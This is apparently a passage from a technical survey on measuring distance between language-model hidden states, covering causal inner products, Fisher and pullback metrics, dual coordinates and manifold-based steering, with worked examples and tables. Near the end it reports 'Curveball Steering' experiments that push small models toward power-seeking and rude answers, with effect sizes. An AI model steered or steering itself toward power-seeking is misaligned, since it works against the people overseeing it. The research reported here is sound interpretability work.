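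Whitening offers a different answer to the objection from coordinate freedom at the final layer. If every unembedding vector w becomes Aw, the covariance C becomes ACAᵀ, and the A's cancel in wᵀC⁻¹w′, so the causal inner product gives the same angles and lengths in any coordinates. These angles are not necessarily meaningful. In the extreme case of Steck and colleagues, whitening the item vectors without first subtracting their mean gives exactly the solution in which each item is similar only to itself. That case does not apply to LLaMA-2, because it has about eight times as many tokens as dimensions.

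Cain whitened a network's hidden states using their own covariance instead of the unembedding covariance, which depends only on the model's weights. This equalised variances that had ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, but it made the metric depend on which inputs the researcher sampled.

### The link to the output

The causal inner product comes from an argument about concepts, but for final hidden states it also has a direct connection to the output. A step δ in the final hidden state, after normalisation, becomes C^(1/2)δ in whitened coordinates, so its squared length is δᵀCδ. The same step changes the logit of token y by w_yᵀδ. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the definition of covariance gives

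δᵀCδ = (1/V) Σ (w_yᵀδ − average change)² = (logit distance)²/V.

Nguyen and Leng use this identity to compute lengths with a single matrix multiplication. For LLaMA-2-7B, this takes about 260 million operations per step, roughly 2% of the operations the model uses to process one token.

To connect this length with KL divergence, write A(h) for the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. The KL divergence from the original distribution p to the new one is

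KL = A(h + δ) − A(h) − δᵀ∇A(h),

as Park and colleagues note in their 2026 work on softmax. The gradient ∇A is the average unembedding vector, with each token weighted by its probability under p. The matrix of second derivatives is the covariance of the unembedding vectors with the same weights, C_p. For small steps, therefore,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀC_p δ.

This extends the two-token formula ½p(1 − p)δ² to any number of tokens. Twice the right-hand side is the squared Fisher length. When every token is equally probable, C_p equals C, so the flat metric is the Fisher metric at the uniform distribution, used at every point.

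Trained models almost never produce a uniform distribution, which in LLaMA-2 would give each token a probability of about 0.00003. The approximation loses information in the example of the four royal words, where the gender step (1, −1) and the language step (0, 2) both have a flat length of one.

| Probabilities of king, queen, roi, reine | KL for gender step (nats) | KL for language step (nats) |
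|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

If the model is sure of the language but unsure of the gender, the language step has less than a fifth of the effect. If it is nearly certain of "king", neither step has much effect. The flat length is the same in all six cases. The problem is worse with a real vocabulary, because the flat metric gives equal weight to thousands of tokens that could not plausibly come next. When nearly all the probability is on k tokens, C_p has at most about k − 1 directions with noticeable variance.

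The flat metric does provide a guarantee that holds at every starting point. The variance of the logit changes can never exceed a quarter of their squared range, whatever the probabilities, and the squared range is at most twice the squared logit distance. Adding up the KL divergence along the step then gives

KL ≤ ¼ (logit distance)².

The limit is 1 nat for the steps in the table. A small enough logit distance therefore guarantees a small change in output from any starting point, but the output may also change little when the logit distance is large. For long steps, a small Fisher length at the starting point does not guarantee a small change in output.

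These results apply only to the final hidden state. Lee and colleagues stress that the theory of Park and colleagues does not extend to earlier layers, even though probing and steering for concepts such as sentiment work best in the middle of the network. Carrying the flat metric C back to an earlier layer gives JᵀCJ, where J is the Jacobian from that layer to the final hidden state. This new metric varies from prompt to prompt, so it is no longer flat.

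### Logit differences and probabilities

In 2026, Park and colleagues objected to their own earlier approach because logit differences are not probabilities. Suppose a model gives "king" a probability of 0.6, "King" 0.2 and "ruler" 0.2, and an intervention adds 2 to the logit of "ruler" only. The odds of "king" against "King" remain three to one, but their probabilities fall to 0.26 and 0.09, and "ruler" rises to 0.65. A test that tracked only the odds between the first two words would find no side effect. The 2023 experiments contain a milder example, in which the stronger male-to-female interventions made "woman" the top prediction instead of "queen" after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a".

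The best defence of the flat view is that researchers sometimes want to control relative odds. A fixed vector can shift the odds of "queen" against "king" by exactly the chosen amount in every context without changing capitalisation, although the resulting probabilities depend on how likely the other words were. The newer method is also closer to the old one than the objection suggests. To follow a probe direction β, Park and colleagues now take small steps proportional to C_p⁻¹β, adding a small correction where C_p has no inverse, and recompute C_p after each step. At the uniform distribution, the first step follows C⁻¹β, the same formula as in 2023. Their baseline adds β itself, which corresponds to the ordinary dot product, not the causal one. Their results therefore show that the Euclidean version of the flat view causes side effects, but not how much of the improvement a fixed C⁻¹ would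 have achieved.

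## The case for measuring distance by the output distribution

In their 2026 work on softmax, Park and colleagues define closeness by the model's behaviour instead of a fixed inner product. Two hidden states are close if they produce similar output distributions, however far apart their coordinates are. For example, if a contract and a recipe both make "the" almost certain to come next, their final hidden states are close. This definition requires no list of concepts or sample of hidden states, because the model's weights determine the output of every hidden state.

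### The metric at the final layer

The formula for KL divergence at the final layer has a simple geometric meaning. As before, A is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, also called the log-normaliser. Its gradient, w̄, is the mean unembedding vector under the current prediction. If two final hidden states h and h′, after normalisation, give the distributions p and q, then

KL(p‖q) = A(h′) − A(h) − w̄ᵀ(h′ − h).

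The expression A(h) + w̄ᵀ(h′ − h) is therefore the height at h′ of the plane tangent to the graph of A at h. The KL divergence is the gap at h′ between the graph and this plane. Mathematicians call this gap the Bregman divergence of A. It is never negative because A is convex.

Close to h, the size of the gap depends on how sharply A curves. Its curvature matrix is C_p, the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current prediction. From here on, H stands for this matrix, so the squared Fisher length of a step δ is δᵀHδ.

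In the toy model with "quiet" at (1, 0), "dark" at (0, 1) and "old" at (0, 0), the diagonal entries of H are p(1 − p) for "quiet" and for "dark", and the off-diagonal entries are minus the product of their two probabilities. The last two columns below give the squared Fisher length of a unit vector in the direction (1, −1), which raises "quiet" and lowers "dark", and in the direction (1, 1), which raises both relative to "old".

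| Hidden state | Probabilities of quiet, dark, old | Rows of H | Along (1, −1) | Along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.356, 0.322, 0.322 | (0.229, −0.115), (−0.115, 0.218) | 0.338 | 0.109 |
| (6, 0) | 0.995, 0.0025, 0.0025 | (0.0049, −0.0025), (−0.0025, 0.0025) | 0.0061 | 0.0012 |
| (5, 5) | 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 | (0.250, −0.248), (−0.248, 0.250) | 0.498 | 0.0017 |

At (0.1, 0) the prediction is nearly uniform. At (6, 0) the model gives "quiet" nearly all the probability, and both squared lengths are more than 50 times smaller. At (5, 5) the probability is split about evenly between "quiet" and "dark", with almost none on "old", and a small step along (1, −1) produces about 300 times the KL divergence of an equally long step along (1, 1). That ratio is only about 3 at the nearly uniform point, so no single matrix can reproduce all three rows, even with a different scale factor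 for each.

### Two kinds of straight line

The mean unembedding vector w̄ also provides a second set of coordinates for the hidden state h, which Park and colleagues call its dual coordinates and write φ(h). In the toy model, these are the probabilities of "quiet" and "dark", so the hidden state (2, 1) has dual coordinates (0.665, 0.245). If A is strictly convex, each hidden state has different dual coordinates and can be recovered from them. Hidden states can lie anywhere, but dual coordinates are a weighted average of the unembedding vectors, so they always lie within the region those vectors enclose, which is a triangle in the toy model.

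A path that is straight in hidden-state coordinates is usually curved in dual coordinates, and vice versa. On a straight line between two hidden states, every logit changes linearly, so the probability of each token at the midpoint is proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends, √(p₀(y) p₁(y)). A very low probability at either end pulls this mean down, so the most likely tokens at the midpoint are those that suit both contexts. On a straight line between dual coordinates, the mean unembedding vector changes linearly, which in the toy model means averaging the probabilities themselves.

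Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.79, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.20, and another context swaps the two cities.

| Midpoint | Paris | Berlin | the | Average KL, midpoint to ends | Average KL, ends to midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between hidden states | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Between dual coordinates | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.50 |

The midpoint between the two contexts' hidden states makes "the" the most likely word, though neither context does. Park and colleagues observed this pattern in real models. Between a context that led to "Paris" and one that led to "Berlin", the midpoint of the hidden states made both cities less likely and words such as "the" and "called" more likely. In a model that scores images against captions, a picture of a black-and-white dog was much more probable halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either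 caption. The dual midpoints instead spread the probability over the outputs of both contexts.

The two right-hand columns of the table illustrate a general result that Park and colleagues prove. The straight line between hidden states minimises the weighted average of KL(midpoint‖end), which becomes large if the midpoint gives probability to something that has almost none at one end, so the line behaves like a logical AND. The dual line minimises the weighted average of KL(end‖midpoint), which becomes large if the midpoint gives almost no probability to something that is likely at one end, so it behaves like an OR.

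Park and colleagues describe the dual line as a linear mixture of the two distributions. That description is exact in the toy model but generally only approximate in a language model, because a few thousand dimensions cannot produce every distribution over a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. Their theorem implies that the dual line passes through the distributions the model can produce that are closest to the mixture, measured by KL(mixture‖prediction).

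If H were the same everywhere, the dual coordinates would be a linear function of the hidden state and the two lines would coincide. Park and colleagues conclude that a flat geometry cannot capture the semantic structure of the space. A researcher who wants to represent "one or the other" should average the dual coordinates of two final hidden states, not the hidden states themselves. In general, neither line is the shortest path under the Fisher metric.

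### Carrying the metric to earlier layers

Researchers mostly steer and perturb models at intermediate layers. *FishBack* carries the output metric back to such a layer through J, the Jacobian from that layer to the final hidden state. Substituting J δh for δ gives

KL ≈ ½ δhᵀG δh, with G = JᵀHJ.

G is the pullback Fisher metric. The linear approximation J δh has an error proportional to the square of the step's length. This error does not affect the formula to second order, because KL divergence has no first-order term.

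The earlier layer that turns (a, b) into (ab, a + 3b) can serve as the last layer before the toy model's unembedding. At (2, 1) the final hidden state is (2, 5), and the model gives "dark" a probability of 0.95. J has rows (1, 2) and (1, 3), and JᵀHJ has rows (0.006, 0.019) and (0.019, 0.100). Increasing b by 0.1 should therefore produce about 16 times the KL divergence of increasing a by 0.1. The predicted divergence for the change in b is 0.00050 nats, and the true value is 0.00047.

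Lengths under the pullback metric do not depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates at any layer. If h becomes Ah and later weights compensate, a step δh becomes A δh and J becomes JA⁻¹, so J δh and the length of the step stay the same. *FishBack* shows that the metric before a layer can be computed from the metric after it as G = BᵀG′B, where B is the layer's Jacobian, G is the metric before the layer and G′ is the metric after it. A direction has zero length before the layer exactly when B sends it to zero or to a direction that has zero length after the layer.

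Intermediate hidden states at earlier positions in the text also influence the prediction. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, treat the hidden states at all positions as one long vector and compute G for that vector. The trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the part of G for one position measures how strongly changes to the hidden state at that position affect the prediction. It is zero for any token that cannot influence the prediction through the remaining layers. The trace measures a token's importance more directly than its attention weight does, because the attention weight does not show whether the information the token contributes affects the output.

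Mudarisov and colleagues also relate G to the loss. If the model's prediction is close to the target distribution, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the hidden states is G plus a small remainder. However, the target in ordinary text is a single token, which the model rarely predicts with near certainty. In their tests, most of the change in the ordinary prediction loss after a small perturbation came from a linear term that G does not contain. G predicted the change in loss well when the target was the model's own unperturbed output. G measures how much a prediction changes, but not whether it gets better or worse.

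### Why the Fisher metric in particular

One could carry other output metrics back through the Jacobian. Cavanagh and colleagues also construct versions from the Euclidean distance between probability vectors and from the angle between them. In terms of probabilities, the squared Fisher length of a small change is

Σ (dp_y)²/p_y,

so changing a token's probability by 0.001 counts 50 times as much if the probability was 0.01 as it does if the probability was 0.5. The Euclidean version omits the division by p_y and treats the two changes alike.

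The main theoretical argument for the Fisher metric is Chentsov's theorem. It concerns sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep all the information in the data about which distribution the data came from. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias ten times, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias. According to the theorem, the Fisher metric is, apart from an overall scale, the only metric on probability distributions whose lengths never change when a sufficient statistic replaces the data.

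Duplicate tokens show why this property is attractive. Suppose a vocabulary contained two copies of "quiet", and the model always divided the word's probability equally between them. Knowing which copy appeared would give no extra information about the model's hidden state. If the probability of "quiet" changes by dp, each copy changes by dp/2 and has probability p/2, so together they contribute 2 × (dp/2)²/(p/2), or (dp)²/p, the same as a single token. The squared Euclidean contribution would fall from (dp)² to (dp)²/2. Logit distance would also change, because it counts every token equally.

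Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, notes that the original theorem applies to finite sets of outcomes, such as a vocabulary. But the theorem requires one rule that works for all statistical models on such sets, and a particular family of distributions might still have a natural metric of its own. Dowty proves that the Fisher metric is again the only possibility, up to scale, for exponential families, which include the distributions that softmax produces from a fixed set of unembedding vectors. The proof assumes a mild regularity condition, invariance under the family's standard sufficient statistics, and that n independent samples multiply squared length by n.

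Picozzi concludes from Chentsov's theorem that the space of outputs has a privileged geometry even though the space of hidden states does not. This is a strong argument if the aim is to measure statistical distinguishability, but a researcher may want to measure something else. The Fisher metric does not depend on what the tokens mean. Moving a small amount of probability from "quiet" to "silent" counts the same as moving it from "quiet" to "haunted" if "silent" and "haunted" were equally probable beforehand. A safety researcher might care much more about one of these changes. The theorem also concerns only small changes, so it does not establish that KL divergence is the right measure for large ones.

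### The Fisher–Rao distance

The Fisher metric assigns a length to any path through the space of distributions, and the length of the shortest path between two distributions is their Fisher–Rao distance. *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher-Rao Distance* (2023) derives it by replacing each probability p_y with 2√p_y. The squares of these numbers sum to 4, so every distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius two. A small change dp_y becomes dp_y/√p_y, which means that ordinary length on the sphere equals Fisher length. The shortest path is an arc of a great circle, and its length is the radius times the angle between the two points:

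ρ(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σ √(p_y q_y)).

If the two distributions have no outcomes in common, the sum is zero, the angle is a right angle and the distance reaches its maximum of π, whereas KL divergence is infinite. The Fisher–Rao distance is also symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, unlike KL divergence. When the toy model's hidden state moves from (2, 1) to (2, −2), the distance between the output distributions before and after the move is 0.78.

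Merging outcomes never increases the distance, as *Approximation and bounding techniques for the Fisher-Rao distances between parametric statistical models* (2024) proves. If "dark" and "old" counted as one outcome in the toy example, the distance would fall to 0.49. Similarly, according to *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023), summarising the data never lengthens a small step, and a sufficient statistic leaves its length unchanged. Picozzi compares models with different vocabularies by merging each next-token distribution into a distribution over the first byte of the remaining text.

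The statistician Harold Hotelling considered this distance in a handwritten note in 1929, and C. R. Rao published the idea in 1945. Shun-ichi Amari developed the wider field of information geometry. In 1998 he used the Fisher metric to choose better training steps for neural networks, a method called the natural gradient.

The pullback construction entered machine learning through generative models of images, which turn a short latent vector into a picture. A straight line between two latent vectors can pass through regions that don't produce realistic pictures. In 2018, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg proposed using JᵀJ to measure latent distances by their effect on the generated data, so that shortest paths would follow the data. In 2022, Arvanitidis and colleagues replaced the Euclidean metric on the data with the Fisher metric of the model's output distribution, which gives a latent metric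 of the same form as G. Cavanagh and colleagues point out that these studies started from a low-dimensional latent space and used the geometry mainly for interpolation and clustering. In a language model, the starting space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and many directions have little or no effect on the output.

### How far the metric departs from Euclidean distance

*FishBack* computed G exactly for GPT-2-small at 100 contexts per layer and compared it with the closest multiple of the identity matrix, cI, which gives Euclidean distance up to scale. It measured the deviation as ‖G − cI‖/‖G‖, using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). It also reports an effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of G's eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to one. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k.

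| Layer | Median deviation | Median effective rank | Share of 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.6% | 18 | 2.4% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 29 | 3.7% |
| 9 | 97.8% | 117 | 15.2% |
| 11 | 98.0% | 131 | 17.1% |

The effective rank also varied widely between contexts. At layer 9, it ranged from 39 to 152 across the middle half of contexts. The median ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest was between 49 and 95 million, so the predicted KL divergences of two small steps of equal Euclidean length can differ by that factor.

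The deviation percentages are less dramatic than they look, and the effective rank is more informative. *FishBack* proves that the deviation depends only on how concentrated the eigenvalues are, and it approaches 100% quickly. A metric that weighted 5% of the directions equally and gave the others zero length would deviate by √0.95, or 97.5%.

Cavanagh and colleagues misreport the result as a deviation of more than 97% in spectral norm, which for a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. In that norm, the closest multiple of the identity, cI, deviates from G by at most 50%, since c can lie halfway between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of G.

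The exact computation takes too much compute for larger models. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, *FishBack* instead computes the product of G with chosen vectors, without forming G itself. It estimates the product with J by perturbing the hidden state slightly in both directions along each vector, applies H using only the 1,000 most probable tokens, and then applies Jᵀ by automatic differentiation. It uses 140 such products to estimate the 50 largest eigenvalues. At the early and middle layers of both models, the median effective rank was between 3 and 6, which is less than 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions.

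This does not show that the eigenvalues are more concentrated in larger models than in GPT-2-small. Because only 50 eigenvalues were used, the effective rank could not have exceeded 50, or 1.2% of the dimensions. It would probably still be low if the omitted eigenvalues were included. If they held a tenth of the total, spread evenly, an effective rank of 5 would rise only to about 14. The choice of contexts may matter more. The measurements on the two larger models came from steering tests on verb endings, for which *FishBack* selected positions where the three most probable tokens were all relevant verb forms and together had at least 70% of the probability. When so few tokens are plausible, H has only a few large eigenvalues.

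Mudarisov and colleagues also found concentration on a wider range of text, measuring several language models on Wikipedia articles and two collections of web text. They defined effective rank differently, as the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. This effective rank grew with depth but stayed far below the hidden dimension. At almost every layer, perturbations along the leading eigenvectors produced KL divergences orders of magnitude larger than equally long perturbations in the remaining directions. Picozzi studied models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that, in standardised coordinates, the second to about the eightieth eigenvalues of the output metric fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. Because this decline is gradual, there is no obvious cut-off between important and unimportant directions.

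All these measurements count against Euclidean distance more than against flat metrics in general. A flat metric can weight some directions far more than others, as long as it does so in the same way everywhere. Rejecting every flat metric would require showing that G changes substantially from one context to another, which comparing G with cI separately at each context cannot do. At the final layer, H depends on the prediction, which rules out a flat metric. At earlier layers, a single well-chosen matrix may still capture much of what G has in common across prompts. Picozzi averages G over several reference prompts to obtain one metric for reuse on others.

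### What the metric leaves out

If a change to a hidden state does not affect the output, the pullback metric gives it zero length. Cavanagh and colleagues call G degenerate because it does not separate all distinct points, as a true metric must. The problem is severe when the input is a whole message. A ten-token message to Qwen3-0.6B has 10,240 coordinates, but they affect the output only through a final hidden state with 1,024, so at least 9,216 independent directions have zero length. Some of these directions may still affect the output over a longer path, because a direction with zero length at one point may not have zero length at another.

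This is the intended result if the question is how the current output will change, but this distance discards too much for other purposes. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, notes that directions of zero length are locally indistinguishable in their effect on the prediction. A researcher studying what information a hidden state contains may still want to distinguish them. For example, the contract and the recipe that both lead to "the" have very different contents, and a linear probe could probably tell them apart from their hidden states.

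The output distribution covers only the next token. In *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, Zhang (2025) argues that a final hidden state contains information about later tokens beyond what the next one reveals, and offers this to explain the success of programs that speed up text generation by drafting several tokens from one hidden state. In a standard transformer, changing the final hidden state can affect later text only through the choice of the next token. Changing a hidden state at an earlier layer can also affect later text through attention at later positions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to begin its reply with "Well" and then answer yes or no. A change at an early layer might reverse the answer while leaving "Well" almost certain, and the metric for the first token would give this change almost no length.

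*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) extends the measure to whole sequences by adding up a Fisher cost for every generated token. The method replaces the KL divergence at each token with its quadratic estimate, which can be too high or too low. It also averages over text that the unsteered model would write, although the steered model may write something else. This second approximation should get worse as the intervention changes the text more.

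G varies from point to point, so it directly gives the lengths of small steps only. For two hidden states that are far apart, the computed distance depends on where G is evaluated. In the two-token case, a step that takes the logit gap from 8 to −4 has a Fisher length of 0.22 using G at the start and 1.59 using G at the end. Adding up the lengths of many small steps along the way gives 2.84, because the path crosses the decision boundary, where G is largest. With two tokens there is only one route between the distributions, so 2.84 is also their Fisher–Rao distance. In a language model, a straight line between two hidden states can be longer than the Fisher–Rao distance between their outputs, but never shorter. Finding the shortest path through hidden states would require computing G at many points along many candidate paths.

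## The case for distance along the surface that activations occupy

Output-based metrics assign a length to every step from every point in the space of hidden states, including points that no prompt would produce. Another approach starts from the hidden states of real prompts. If these lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, a straight line between two of them may leave the surface, and the relevant distance may be the one along the surface.

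### Chords and arcs

Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold. A manifold looks flat up close, as a circle looks like a straight line and the Earth's surface looks like a plane. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it, which is one for a circle and two for the Earth's surface. A geodesic is a shortest path along the manifold between two points, and its length is the distance along the surface.

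Suppose a model places its hidden states for the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. For two days k steps apart, where k is at most 3, the arc between them has length 2πk/7. The Euclidean distance between them is the length of the chord, 2 sin(πk/7).

| Days | Chord | Arc | Arc divided by chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Tuesday | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Monday to Wednesday | 1.56 | 1.80 | 1.15 |
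| Monday to Thursday | 1.95 | 2.69 | 1.38 |

The arc and straight-line distances nearly agree for neighbouring days. Along the arc, Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, but only 2.2 times as far in a straight line. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre of the circle and 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, so steering along that line would put the model in a state unlike its usual state for any day.

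### From cosine similarity to distance along the surface

Modell and colleagues treat a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year and the number of days separating them. The first of their two assumptions about how a model represents these values is that each value z has its own vector φ(z) of length one, which changes continuously with z. This gives the vectors the same overall shape as the values, so a timeline becomes a curve and a yearly cycle becomes a loop. However, the curve could still stretch some parts of the timeline more than others.

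The other assumption concerns nearby values. If d is the distance between z and z′, the cosine similarity of their vectors is g(d²), where g is some smooth function that decreases at zero. For vectors of length one,

‖φ(z′) − φ(z)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²).

Since g(0) is 1, the right-hand side is close to −2g′(0)d² when d is small. A small change in the value therefore moves the vector a Euclidean distance of about √(−2g′(0)) times d. Dividing a long path into many small steps and adding up their lengths gives the theorem:

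length along the surface = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the feature.

On the circle of weekdays, two points an angle d apart have cosine similarity cos d, which is about 1 − d²/2 for small d. Therefore g′(0) is −½ and the factor is 1, so distance along the surface equals the angle.

The result holds however cosine similarity behaves for distant values. But g must be the same everywhere, so that one day's difference reduces the similarity as much in March as in October. The proof relies mainly on this requirement, which was not met in the first version of one test. Modell and colleagues took GPT-2-small's hidden states for the years 1900 to 1999 and used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part that represents the year. They estimated distances along the curve by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links. The years were in almost perfect order,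 but later years were further apart than earlier ones.

Modell and colleagues then measured the difference between years on the scale log(2019 − year), because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. On this scale, the gap between 1998 and 1999 is nearly six times the gap between 1900 and 1901, and the correlation with distance along the curve was 0.99. The logarithmic scale is plausible, but they chose it after the calendar scale had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. For calendar dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the correlation with distance around a yearly circle was 0.97. The evidence for a colour wheel in the same model was weaker. The date and colour tests used only the first few principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and the remaining components had clear structure too.

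Modell and colleagues suggest why a model might represent years along a curve through many dimensions instead of a straight line. Later layers use hidden states largely through weighted sums of their coordinates. If the years lie on a straight line, such a sum can compute only a linear function of the year. If they lie on a curve with coordinates proportional to the year, its square and its cube, the sum can compute any cubic function.

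### Matching a curve of activations to a curve of outputs

The theorem links distance along the surface to differences in a concept, not to changes in the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied the link to output directly in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 28, near the end of the network.

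The researchers reduced the hidden states to 64 principal components and averaged the results across all prompts with the same correct answer. They fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through these averages. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and has two ends for letters and ages.

To fit a matching curve in the outputs, they added up the probabilities of different spellings of each answer, put all remaining tokens into a single "other" category, and averaged the distributions in the same way. They then fitted a curve on the sphere where the square roots of the probabilities lie. The curve's length is a sum of small Hellinger distances, ‖√p − √q‖/√2. For small steps, the Hellinger distance is the Fisher length divided by 2√2, so distance along the output curve is proportional to Fisher length, calculated for the merged categories instead of the full vocabulary.

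Wurgaft and colleagues then compared distances between pairs of points. They also steered the model from the average activation for one answer to the average for another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. At each step they measured the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln Σ√(p_y q_y), from the output to the nearest point on the output curve, and they added up these distances over the 50 steps.

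| Task | Correlation with output-curve distance: along activation curve | Correlation with output-curve distance: straight line | Total departure from output curve: steering along curve | Total departure from output curve: steering in straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

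The correlations of 0.999 are weaker evidence than they look, because Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the correct order of the letters and ages when they fitted both curves. If the answers are roughly evenly spaced along each curve, both distances are roughly proportional to the number of answers in between, so they will correlate strongly whatever the order. Fitting both curves in the same scrambled order would be a useful control. The weekday and month results avoid part of this problem because the order came from the angles of the averages in the first two principal components of the hidden states.

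Steering along the curve moved the model's answer smoothly through the intermediate values, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between answers that were not neighbours, and near the middle of some paths the "other" category had more probability than any single answer. The total departure from the output curve was 2.6 to 3.0 times as large for straight lines as for the curve.

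The departures for weekdays were small in absolute terms. The average per step was about 0.007 along the curve and 0.019 in a straight line, which correspond to overlaps Σ√(p_y q_y) of about 99% and 98% with a natural output. For ages, the overlaps were about 90% and 76%. The small weekday averages are compatible with the jumps, because a path that jumps from one ordinary answer to another is far from the output curve only during the jump.

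The two steering methods also differ in more than the shape of their paths. The activation curve passes through the average hidden state for every intermediate answer, so it is not surprising that the model gives those answers along the way. A path of short straight segments between neighbouring averages might do just as well, and testing it would show how much the smooth curvature contributes. Steering along the curve also replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's hidden state, while straight-line steering replaced the whole hidden state. This may account for some of the difference in the outputs.

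Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from the outputs. They chose 20 distributions along the output curve and searched for a path of hidden states that would produce them, starting from a straight line. They measured how closely this path followed the activation curve with an R² score, which is 1 for a path lying entirely on the curve. The scores were between 0.75 and 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the score was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line. Because the search started from a straight line, its movement towards the activation curve is good evidence that the geometries of the activations and outputs are related. But the scores leave room for substantial differences, and the search was restricted to 32 principal components of natural hidden states, which excluded many other solutions.

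### Surfaces with two dimensions, and a model of images

Two more tasks used surfaces instead of curves. In the first, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a sequence of 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring points. The model learned from this context which words could come next. Distances along the surfaces fitted to activations and outputs correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight lines. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the predicted row but barely changed the column, and moving along the other did the reverse. In the second task, which used a 9 × 9 grid wrapped into a cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 along the surfaces and 0.81 for straight lines.

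They also trained a small network to predict the next image in a simulation of a car trying to climb out of a valley. Steering along the curve of hidden states moved the car smoothly up the hill. Steering along a straight line produced images of a blurred or ambiguously placed car that then jumped to its destination.

For this network, distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances had a correlation of only 0.06. However, the "output" here was a set of probabilities for the car's position, not the predicted image. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated these probabilities from the Euclidean distances between a hidden state and the average hidden state for each position. Because both curves came from the same hidden states, some agreement between them was inevitable, and the predicted images are more persuasive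 evidence.

### Density as a measure of length

Wurgaft and colleagues also propose a general formula for a metric based on natural hidden states, although their steering experiments use the fitted curves and surfaces instead. If q(h) is proportional to the density of natural hidden states near h, the squared length of a small step δ is

‖δ‖²/(αq(h) + β),

where α and β are positive constants. Steps through sparsely populated places are long, so the shortest path between two hidden states tends to detour through well-populated places.

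At any one point, this formula assigns the same length to all steps of equal Euclidean length, whatever their direction. It therefore cannot account for the large differences that *FishBack* found between directions in GPT-2-small. The formula may be useful for choosing a path, but it is a poor predictor of how much a step will change the output.

### Curved steering for broader behaviours

Weekdays and letters are convenient because the answers form a known sequence. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied curved paths to behaviours that have no such sequence, including power-seeking and rudeness. Using a technique called polynomial kernel PCA, the method expands each hidden state into products of its coordinates and keeps 20 combinations of those products. It adds a fixed step in this new space, then approximately converts the result back into a hidden state. The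 same step can change different hidden states in different ways.

Curved steering usually had a larger effect than a fixed vector on multiple-choice questions, but its results on open-ended ones were mixed. On multiple-choice questions, it raised the probability that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct would choose the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the fixed vector. Across two small models and four such behaviours, it had the larger effect in seven of eight cases. In open-ended replies, tested on four traits, it did better in three of eight cases, worse in four and equally well in one. On the Llama model, it increased a rudeness score by 26 points out of 100, while the fixed vector increased it by 86.

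Raval and colleagues also argue that the hidden states themselves are curved. They trained autoencoders to compress hidden states into short codes, then compared the geodesic distance between pairs of codes with the Euclidean distance. The ratio was often well above 1. But they measured the two distances in different spaces. The geodesic distance was the Euclidean length of the path that the decoder produces in the space of hidden states, while the Euclidean distance was measured between the codes. A decoder that multiplied every code by 3 would give a ratio of 3 even if the space were flat, so a high ratio may reflect the scale of the codes rather than curvature.

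### Fisher length on the surface

A distance can also combine the surface with the output. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, assumes that the hidden states at each layer lie on a smooth manifold and measures steps along it with the Fisher metric. At the final layer, let the columns of a matrix T be k independent directions along a k-dimensional surface. A small step along the surface is then Tz, where z is a list of k numbers, and its squared Fisher length is

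zᵀ(TᵀHT)z.

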